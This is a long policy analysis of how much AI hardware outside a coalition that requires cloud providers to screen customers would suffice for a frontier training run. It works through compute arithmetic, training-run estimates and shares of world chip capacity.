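# How much compute outside a customer-screening coalition is enough for a frontier AI training run

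## Customer screening, holdouts and the arithmetic of a training run

Developers train the strongest AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres for weeks or months. Building and maintaining that much hardware is impractical for most developers, so they rent it from cloud companies. Some proposals for governing AI would therefore require the companies that operate the chips to identify their customers and report very large jobs to a government.

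A customer-screening duty binds only the operators that a participating country's law can reach. If some countries (the coalition) adopt it and others (the holdouts) do not, some AI hardware stays outside the scheme, and a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny can look for chips there. How much this matters depends on how much hardware is outside and how much a developer would need.

### What a screening duty asks for

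The phrase "know your customer" comes from banking. US banks have to identify their customers and the people who ultimately own corporate customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested something similar for computing, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) developed the suggestion into a detailed scheme for the US.

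Under their scheme, a provider would collect a customer's company name, proof of incorporation and list of directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least a quarter of it. It would check all this against government registries and ask, in general terms, what the computing power is for. It would then monitor usage, since a customer can sign a small contract and keep adding to it. The provider would report any customer who fits a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a US trade blacklist or one that wants far more computing power than current leading models require. An international agreement could go further and require a report on every job above a certain size, whoever the customer is.

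Egan and Heim measured size by the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's chips perform. Providers can estimate this number from the chip-hours they already bill for, without looking at the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim proposed starting the threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. A provider would get warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any unscreened customer who reached it. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would either use far less than the threshold or go well past it from the start.

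The scheme has weaknesses, which its designers acknowledged. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and with what networking, but usually not what the chips are computing. A customer can also split one big job into several small ones. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, people similarly spread their money over several accounts or days, until Congress made the splitting itself a crime. To detect split computing jobs, rival cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, which US antitrust law may restrict.

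### Where such duties stand in late 2026

The international version is still a proposal. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and determine whether they were using US data centres to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025.

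In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote use of controlled chips as well as their shipment (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). After the vote, the law firm Latham & Watkins described the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. Under a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced in June, cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

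The nearest thing to a customer-screening duty now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export-control rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres that use advanced chips based on US technology to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. These data centres need a licence to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip scores roughly 15,800 on that scale, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

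This is quite different from what Egan and Heim had in mind. The threshold applies to the speed of the hardware, not the total operations a customer accumulates, so a customer with 700 H100s stays below it however long the chips run. Whether a customer needs a licence also depends on where it is headquartered, so a French lab could rent a hundred times as much hardware without one.

### How a holdout creates uncovered compute

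Screening duties fall on operators, so hardware is uncovered when its operator has no duty to check who the customer is. Egan and Heim warned that if the US adopted a scheme alone, it might push customers who value privacy highly towards places with lighter rules. The gap is therefore partly a product of the scheme, since demand can move to uncovered hardware.

A term like "Chinese compute" can refer to where the chips are, who owns them or who is using them. People often conflate these three situations, which need separate treatment.

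Hardware located in a holdout is the plainest case. Outside governments can estimate how much there is from satellite images and intelligence work, but a coalition regulator cannot order a local operator to name its customers. The coalition does have some leverage at the point of sale. Under a US rule of January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), exporters may apply to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. The recipient must screen remote users with "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, and the applicant must hand over a list of remote users with links to China, Russia and several other places. The screening depends on the buyer's conduct after delivery, because an exporter cannot call the chips back. The US has also begun to threaten host countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department may impose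 import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

A firm from a holdout country may own its hardware but keep it abroad, as when a Chinese company builds a data centre in Malaysia. If the host country belongs to the coalition, its law applies to the data centre regardless of who owns it. But a know-your-customer duty requires a customer, and a company that trains models on its own chips has none. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable to cover large in-house users too, but left the question for further work. An agreement that omits them would let both foreign companies and the coalition's own technology companies train models on their own chips inside the coalition without being screened.

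If the host is itself a holdout, its hardware is already outside the coalition's screening, and counting it by both location and owner would count it twice. US export rules depend on both location and ownership. The January rule keeps a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese-owned firms outside China. The November rule adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions.

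The remaining case is hardware inside the coalition that someone in a holdout rents over the internet. Senator McCormick's office (2025) gave the standard example, a Chinese firm renting a cluster of export-controlled chips in an overseas data centre. For years US export law did not restrict such rentals. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the government took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling cloud computing was not an export. A data centre could therefore rent a chip to a customer who could not lawfully have received the chip itself.

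Renting from a covered provider is the easy case for a screening coalition, because the provider has to screen customers wherever they are and can cut off their access at any moment. These rentals escape screening only if the customer hides behind a shell company or splits the job. That is a serious enforcement problem, but it has little to do with how many chips the holdout hosts. A count of uncovered compute should therefore start with hardware located outside the coalition, add any in-house hardware that the screening duty doesn't cover, and leave out properly screened rentals.

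### From chips to operations

An AI model is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers through many additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast a machine does it. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters here because a training run requires a certain amount of work, and a holdout's hardware does that work at a certain speed.

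AI chips differ in speed, so they are usually counted in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations a second) in the 16-bit number format commonly used for training, and a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100e. The conversion is crude because it ignores the chip's memory and the speed of its links to other chips, either of which can slow a real run. It also has to use the same number format for both chips, because most AI chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

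No real run achieves peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or repairs. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable working value for a large, well-managed run.

With these pieces the calculation is a single multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

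One H100e used for 30 days, or one accelerator-month, runs for 30 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, which is about 2.6 million. It performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million = 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP, rounded here to 10^21. That is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, the conversion a cloud company would need under Egan and Heim's scheme. For instance, a bill for 70 million H100-hours corresponds to about 10^26 FLOP. The provider would be guessing that utilisation is 40%, but if it were 30% or 50%, the answer would change by only a quarter.

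Running 100,000 H100e for three months gives 300,000 accelerator-months. At 10^21 FLOP per accelerator-month, that is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, though whether a run of that size still counts as frontier is a separate question. In theory, 300,000 H100e could do the same work in one month, and 25,000 could do it in a year. In practice, the chips on a single run have to exchange results constantly, so extra chips help only if the links between them are fast enough. A developer who takes a year may also finish with a model that competitors have already passed.

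Developers also need compute beyond the final run. Egan and Heim note that they refine a system through repeated attempts, so total use could be two to four times the compute of the final run. A developer planning the run above might need between 6 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in total.

The multiplication works for any use of the chips, but different uses need quite different amounts of compute. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Someone who fine-tunes a model that another developer pre-trained may need only a small fraction of the original compute.

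Inference, which means running the finished model to produce output, has no natural total at which the job is done. The hardware it needs depends on how much output an operator wants at any one time. This is a matter of speed, so a threshold in total operations fits it badly. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme. Hardware far too small for pre-training could still be plenty for either of the other uses.

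Even for pre-training alone, the size of a gap depends on how one measures it. Suppose a holdout has 100,000 H100e, and that this is half of one percent of the world's stock. As a share of world capacity, the gap is tiny. Yet if all the chips are on one campus with fast links throughout, they can complete the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in three months. If they are spread over twenty sites of 5,000 each, the largest site can complete only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, a twentieth as much. In either case the holdout has 1.2 million accelerator-months a year, which is enough in total for four such runs, but if the chips are spread out, a developer could use them that way only if twenty distant sites can train one model together. A coalition deciding whether it can accept this holdout has to choose which of these measures to use.

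## Which training run counts as a frontier run

The 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in the example above takes 300,000 accelerator-months. Whether a holdout with that much hardware is a problem depends on what someone wants to train there. Such a run would have been more than ten times the size of GPT-4's in 2023, but in late 2026 it may be about the size of the one that trained one of the strongest models on sale.

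A "frontier run" may mean a run of a size set in law, the largest run anyone has done, a run with enough compute to reach a particular capability, or all the compute a developer uses on the way to a finished model. For late 2026, the compute required ranges from about 10,000 accelerator-months to several million depending on the definition, so a coalition has to choose its target before it can say how much hardware is enough.

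### A size written into law

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses 10^26. These thresholds are the easiest targets to work with because they don't require guessing what other developers are doing. A 10^25 run takes 10,000 accelerator-months, which 3,300 H100e can supply in three months. A 10^26 run takes ten times as much compute.

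A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful for identifying frontier runs as more models pass it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Three months later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, or anywhere from 10 to 80 under other assumptions about investment, and more than 200 by 2030.

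A fixed compute threshold can also become too high, because developers learn to build better models with the same compute. In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models take to train. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. A coalition that defined a frontier run as one using at least 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss runs that produced some of the year's leading models.

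### The largest run so far

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, equivalent to 500,000 accelerator-months, or 167,000 H100e for three months. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six).

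Very few of the figures behind such trends come from developers. Epoch AI gives a confidence level for each estimate in its list of large models, which runs to mid-2025. Inflection AI reported the compute for Inflection-2. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, can be calculated from the known number of parameters and amount of training data. The estimate for Grok-2 is based on training time, available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk.

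Less information is available about models such as GPT-4o, so Epoch estimated their compute from test scores. It used models of known compute to fit a curve relating compute to the score on each test, then read off the compute that matched the unknown model's scores. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. The method also tends to overstate the compute of newer models, because better training techniques let them match the scores of older, larger models. Epoch declined to use it on Gemini 2.0 Pro for that reason. Epoch labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

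The 2026 figures are even less certain. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the year's largest models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, were trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. He based this on the hardware that a leading developer could probably devote to one run, about 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, rather than on information from Anthropic.

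Under the convention used here, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP should take about 430,000 H100e, more than twice as many as in Nesov's estimate. The estimates differ because Nesov assumed training in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in the 16-bit format. An operation in one estimate can therefore take half as much chip time as an operation in another, and published figures often omit the format.

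*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion of McCandlish's disclosure, notes his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Nesov replied by lowering his estimate for each of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. Over three months, 25,000 H100s would supply 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under McCandlish's limit.

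He also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and he worked through a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 in 16-bit operations. He guessed 1.5 × 10^27 for a still larger model, whose pre-training he understood Anthropic had postponed until January 2027. He had earlier expected the leading models of 2027 to take 6 × 10^27 in 8-bit operations.

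Anthropic has disclosed only an upper limit on training compute for most of its 2026 models. The figures for its largest models are inferences, and the person who made the best-known one has since lowered his assumptions. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, far more than any of the estimates above. Some developer may have done a much bigger run in private, but planning on the trend line alone would be unwise.

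A more basic problem with this target is that the largest run may not produce the strongest model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) noted that Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any other model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, likely more, for months. OpenAI did not do a run that large, he said, because it needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments, and because reinforcement learning on an existing model was giving similar gains for a fraction of the cost. A holdout developer would face the same choice, and could sensibly decide against matching the largest run even if it had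 the chips.

### The compute behind a given capability

A coalition that worries about a particular capability, such as breaking into computer networks, needs to know how much compute it takes to train a model that has it. It has little reason to care whether the training run was the largest of its year. The compute required falls every year as developers find better training methods and data.

It is hard to say how fast the compute needed to match a given model falls. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 cut it to about a third. By that estimate, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with the newer methods could match it with about 10^26.

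Another comparison gives a higher figure for the reduction in compute. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, at most a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. But according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which would explain part of the fivefold difference.

Epoch AI reports a much faster fall in the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Using these figures in a calculation about training would be a mistake, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or developers cut their margins. Prices can even fall because training compute rose, as when a developer trains a small model more heavily so that it performs like a big one.

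Uncertainty about how fast the compute requirement falls matters a good deal after a few years. Suppose a capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, or 100,000 H100e for three months. Two years from now, the same three-month run would take about 11,000 H100e if the requirement falls threefold a year, or 4,000 if it falls fivefold.

A holdout whose hardware never grows can fall further behind the largest training run while getting closer to the compute needed for a given capability. For example, a holdout with 33,000 H100e can do a 10^26 FLOP run in three months. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, the holdout goes in one year from having a fifth of the compute needed to match it to having a twenty-fifth. But over the same year, the holdout would gain enough compute to train a capability that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, if the compute required falls by two-thirds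 each year. A coalition that looked only at the largest run could conclude that the holdout is falling too far behind to matter, even as it becomes able to train something it could not train before.

backslashN thought Anthropic's disclosure was "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that whether it was depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that those capabilities may first appear in the largest models, which the disclosure doesn't cover.

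Compute figures for small, strong models may also leave out the compute used to train larger models that they learned from. Nesov suspects that Anthropic partly trained one of its Opus models on the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, the Opus run might have used less than 10^26 FLOP but depended on a much larger earlier run. A developer in a holdout without access to a model like Mythos could not repeat the Opus run with the same compute. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

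Using this target also requires a way to tell when two models are equally capable. One candidate is pre-training loss, a measure of how well a newly pre-trained model compresses text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to set limits for themselves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in response but noted drawbacks, including that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can have very different capabilities.

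### The whole programme

All the figures so far are for final training runs. Before one starts, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. The spending figures come from stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

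| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares mean that the companies spent between four and ten times the cost of their final runs. Egan and Heim had suggested two to four times. The comparison isn't exact, since some of a year's research contributes only to later models. Denain and Wu also caution that they measured dollars rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower. For a coalition that counts chips, though, dollars are arguably the better guide, because a developer still has to have the chips that sit idle between experiments.

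Frontier programmes of this kind are now very large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of the 2025 total went to research and training. That implies the equivalent of about 500,000 H100e used for this work all year, or five to six million accelerator-months. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch AI takes to cover all its R&D compute. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a 10^26 FLOP run costs between $110 million and $220 million, at most about 5% of that spending.

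The table below converts each target. The last row applies Denain and Wu's lowest and highest shares to a final run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Target | FLOP | Accelerator-months | H100e for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| SB 53 threshold, and the ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 10^26 | 100,000 | 33,000 |
| Fable 5.0's capability with newer methods (Nesov's guess) | 10^26 | 100,000 | 33,000 |
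| Fable 5.0 as first trained (Nesov's working assumption) | 3 × 10^26 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Grok 4, largest known run (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 500,000 | 167,000 |
| Largest 2026 models (Nesov's earlier estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 million | 430,000 (about 215,000 if 8-bit) |
| Whole programme behind a 3 × 10^26 run | up to 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.3 to 3.1 million | 440,000 to 1 million (110,000 to 260,000 over a year) |

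The last column assumes 40% utilisation and a three-month run, but a real developer might not match either assumption. Denain and Wu assumed only 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the slower-networked chips that Chinese companies use, and less for reinforcement learning. At 20%, every hardware figure for a final run doubles. Developers have also been lengthening their runs, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. A six-month run needs half as many chips.

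### How much of the programme a follower can skip

The programme target assumes that a developer has to find everything out for itself. But a developer in a holdout that wants to match an existing model already knows that it can be done, and it can read papers, hire people who worked on the original and study the model's behaviour. If this help made experiments unnecessary, the programme would need little more compute than the final run, and the last row of the table would be about four to ten times too high.

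Some followers have moved very fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4,000 accelerator-months. That is a tenth of Epoch's guess for o1, which is little more than speculation.

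Followers can also train on text generated by a rival's model, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. As evidence of how much compute distillation saves, Epoch cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. Overall, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

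The spending data give weaker support to the theory that followers can skip the experiments. If they could, final runs should take up most of their budgets. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its budget on final runs, a larger share than OpenAI's, which fits the theory, but more than three-quarters still went to everything else. The 22.6% figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu treat that as a lower bound. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the data cover three companies and have wide error bars.

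These shares may be the wrong measure, however, because a follower could split its budget exactly as OpenAI does and still need far less in total. Its experiments are smaller, and fewer of them fail. At Denain and Wu's prices, Z.ai's $216 million would buy between 100,000 and 200,000 accelerator-months for a whole year of research and training, which is about the chip time of a single 10^26 FLOP run at good utilisation. The filing leaves out research on hardware that Z.ai owns, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but OpenAI's programme was still many times larger. Z.ai's models trail the frontier, so this is the compute needed to follow at a distance.

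Epoch AI doubts that followers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, partly because leaders copy too. They read the followers' papers and hire their researchers, so a shared discovery leaves the gap between them unchanged. This is a good argument about who wins a race, but it matters much less if a coalition is worried about a particular capability. If a discovery cuts the compute needed for that capability to a third, the holdout is closer to reaching it, whatever the leaders do with the same discovery.

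Followers do face other obstacles. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and developers can keep their best models to themselves. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for three internal models that it had not released. It also withholds some of what it has learned about training. When the evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Presumably Anthropic thinks that knowing what worked would save its rivals a lot of work. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably also have to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, since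 there is a limit to what it can gain by imitating another model's answers.

On this evidence, a coalition should expect a follower to need several times the compute of the final run, and treat the final run alone as the worst case. Suppose a developer tries to match Fable 5.0 with a 10^26 FLOP run, which takes 100,000 accelerator-months. The whole programme would take about 440,000 accelerator-months at MiniMax's ratio of total spending to spending on final runs, and about 810,000 at Z.ai's. Spread over a year, that is between 37,000 and 68,000 H100e, compared with 8,000 in the unlikely case that the developer needed no experiments. Many of the experiments are much smaller than the final run, so they can be done on hardware scattered over several sites.

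## Share of world capacity as a measure of the gap

The simplest way to size a coverage gap is to divide the hardware outside the coalition's rules by all the hardware in the world:

uncovered share = uncovered H100e in operation ÷ all H100e in operation

If holdouts operate 1% of the world's AI chips and every other operator screens its customers, coverage is 99%. The remaining 1% is now a large amount of hardware, and it may be enough for a frontier training run.

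### The case for using a share

A coalition could calculate this number at least roughly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and a handful of firms design them. An outsider can therefore estimate the world total from those firms' sales, without knowing where each chip went.

A percentage is also easy to negotiate over. Governments could agree to keep uncovered hardware below 2% of the world total without first agreeing on how large a dangerous training run is, and they wouldn't have to rewrite the agreement whenever faster chips came out. Shares also show which countries have to join. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. A coalition without the US could cover at most 28% of that compute, and one without China at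 most about 90%.

The measure is useful mainly because it tracks what a holdout can do over several years. Final training runs use a small part of a leading developer's hardware, and the rest goes to experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. A holdout with 1% might manage one very large run, but it could not match OpenAI's experiments or serve nearly as many users.

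World capacity is an awkward denominator even for this purpose, because much of it has little to do with frontier AI, such as the chips that select posts for Instagram feeds. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five best-equipped US developers total about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, probably less than half of the capacity running worldwide. A holdout with 200,000 H100e would have had about 1% of the capacity of all AI chips sold by then, but the equivalent of more than 3% of those five developers' combined capacity.

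### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to deliver and install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale when its chips reach a server manufacturer, well before they reach a data centre. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the total delay between sale and operation is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

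The estimates above imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that quarterly sales, measured in computing power, are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, buyers would add about 29 million H100e in 2026, bringing the total to nearly 50 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued, the total would be about 52 million. Assuming the same delays as before, between 30 and 40 million H100e would be running at the end of 2026, so 35 million is a reasonable working figure.

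Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, while the convention for accelerator-months uses a 16-bit format. This makes little difference to the count for most chips, because they gain about as much speed from the shorter format as the H100 does. An H100e in these totals therefore still delivers about 10^21 FLOP a month in 16-bit training.

### What one percent can train

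A coalition that covered 99% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have left enough uncovered hardware to repeat the largest known training run, Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The uncovered 1% is 200,000 H100e. Over three months, they supply 600,000 accelerator-months, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

One percent of world capacity gives the holdout somewhat less compute if the total includes only chips in operation. One percent of 16 million H100e supplies 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, just short of Grok 4. One percent of 12 million supplies 3.6 × 10^26 in the same period, so a run of Grok 4's size would take a little over four months. An agreement would have to specify which total it uses, but choosing the smaller one would delay a determined developer by only a few weeks.

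Each of the smaller runs that produced many of 2026's strongest models would occupy a tiny share of the world's hardware for three months. The table gives the share for each run.

| Training run | H100e needed | Share of 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | Share of 35 million (running at end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 33,000 | 0.17% | 0.1% |
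| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Nesov's working assumption for Fable 5.0 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 | 167,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's earlier estimate for the largest 2026 models | 430,000 | 2.2% | 1.2% |

To rule out a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP by this measure alone, a coalition would need to cover 99.9% of the hardware running at the end of 2026. Any agreement that lets even a few middle-sized countries stay out would probably fall short of that share.

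Measuring the gap by these shares assumes that a developer can use all the uncovered chips for one run. If the total is spread across small data centres in a dozen holdouts, the share overstates what any one developer can do.

### How the sufficient share changes over time

The share of world hardware that is enough for a frontier run depends on two growth rates. If the length of the run stays the same,

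next year's sufficient share = this year's × growth of frontier runs ÷ growth of the world stock

The compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. If both rates continue, the share of world capacity a holdout needs to match the largest run would grow about 1.5-fold each year (5 divided by 3.3), from 0.8% at the end of 2025 to 2.9% at the end of 2028.

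Both rates are uncertain, and the result is sensitive to them. The 90% interval for the annual growth of frontier runs is four- to sixfold. For the stock it is 2.7- to 4.1-fold, according to a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The stock's 3.3-fold average also includes the rush for chips after ChatGPT's release. Quarterly additions to the stock grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant. The table shows how much the sufficient share would multiply each year under different combinations of the two rates.

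| Growth of frontier runs | Stock grows 2.5-fold | Stock grows 3.3-fold | Stock grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Fivefold | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sixfold | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

At the most recent growth rate for the stock, the sufficient share doubles every year. Across the whole table, the share needed at the end of 2028 ranges from just under 0.8% to more than 11%, which is too wide a range for a treaty to depend on any one figure in it.

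The share may also rise more slowly than the middle of the table implies, because part of the growth in training compute comes from longer runs, and a holdout developer can train for longer too. If longer runs account for a third of the fivefold growth (on a logarithmic scale), the amount of hardware used in a frontier run grows only about 2.9-fold a year. That is slightly slower than the older estimate of the stock's growth and slightly faster than the newer one, so the sufficient share would barely change.

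The limited evidence from 2026 is consistent with that. If 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, Grok 4's run would have taken about 1% of them. Nesov's earlier estimate for the largest 2026 models comes to 1.2% of 35 million H100e, or about 0.6% if training used 8-bit precision.

Frontier training runs cannot grow faster than the world's supply of chips for long. In an example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their hardware every year, while the world total triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the world's AI compute. After that, their hardware could grow little faster than the total.

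All of this applies to matching the largest training run. The share of world capacity needed to reach a fixed capability falls over time, because the compute required falls while the stock grows. Suppose a capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, and the requirement falls threefold a year while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The share needed then drops from 0.5% to less than 0.01% in two years.

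A fixed percentage limit would therefore loosen over time for a coalition that cares about capabilities. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year, holdouts could comply with a 1% limit while having 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 500,000 a year later and 1.25 million a year after that. Conversely, if a holdout stayed at 200,000, its share would fall to 0.4% in the first year. That would look like progress for the coalition, but the holdout could still do every training run it could do before.

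### Location, ownership and use

A country's share of world compute can differ a good deal depending on whether one counts by location, ownership or use, as the figures for China show.

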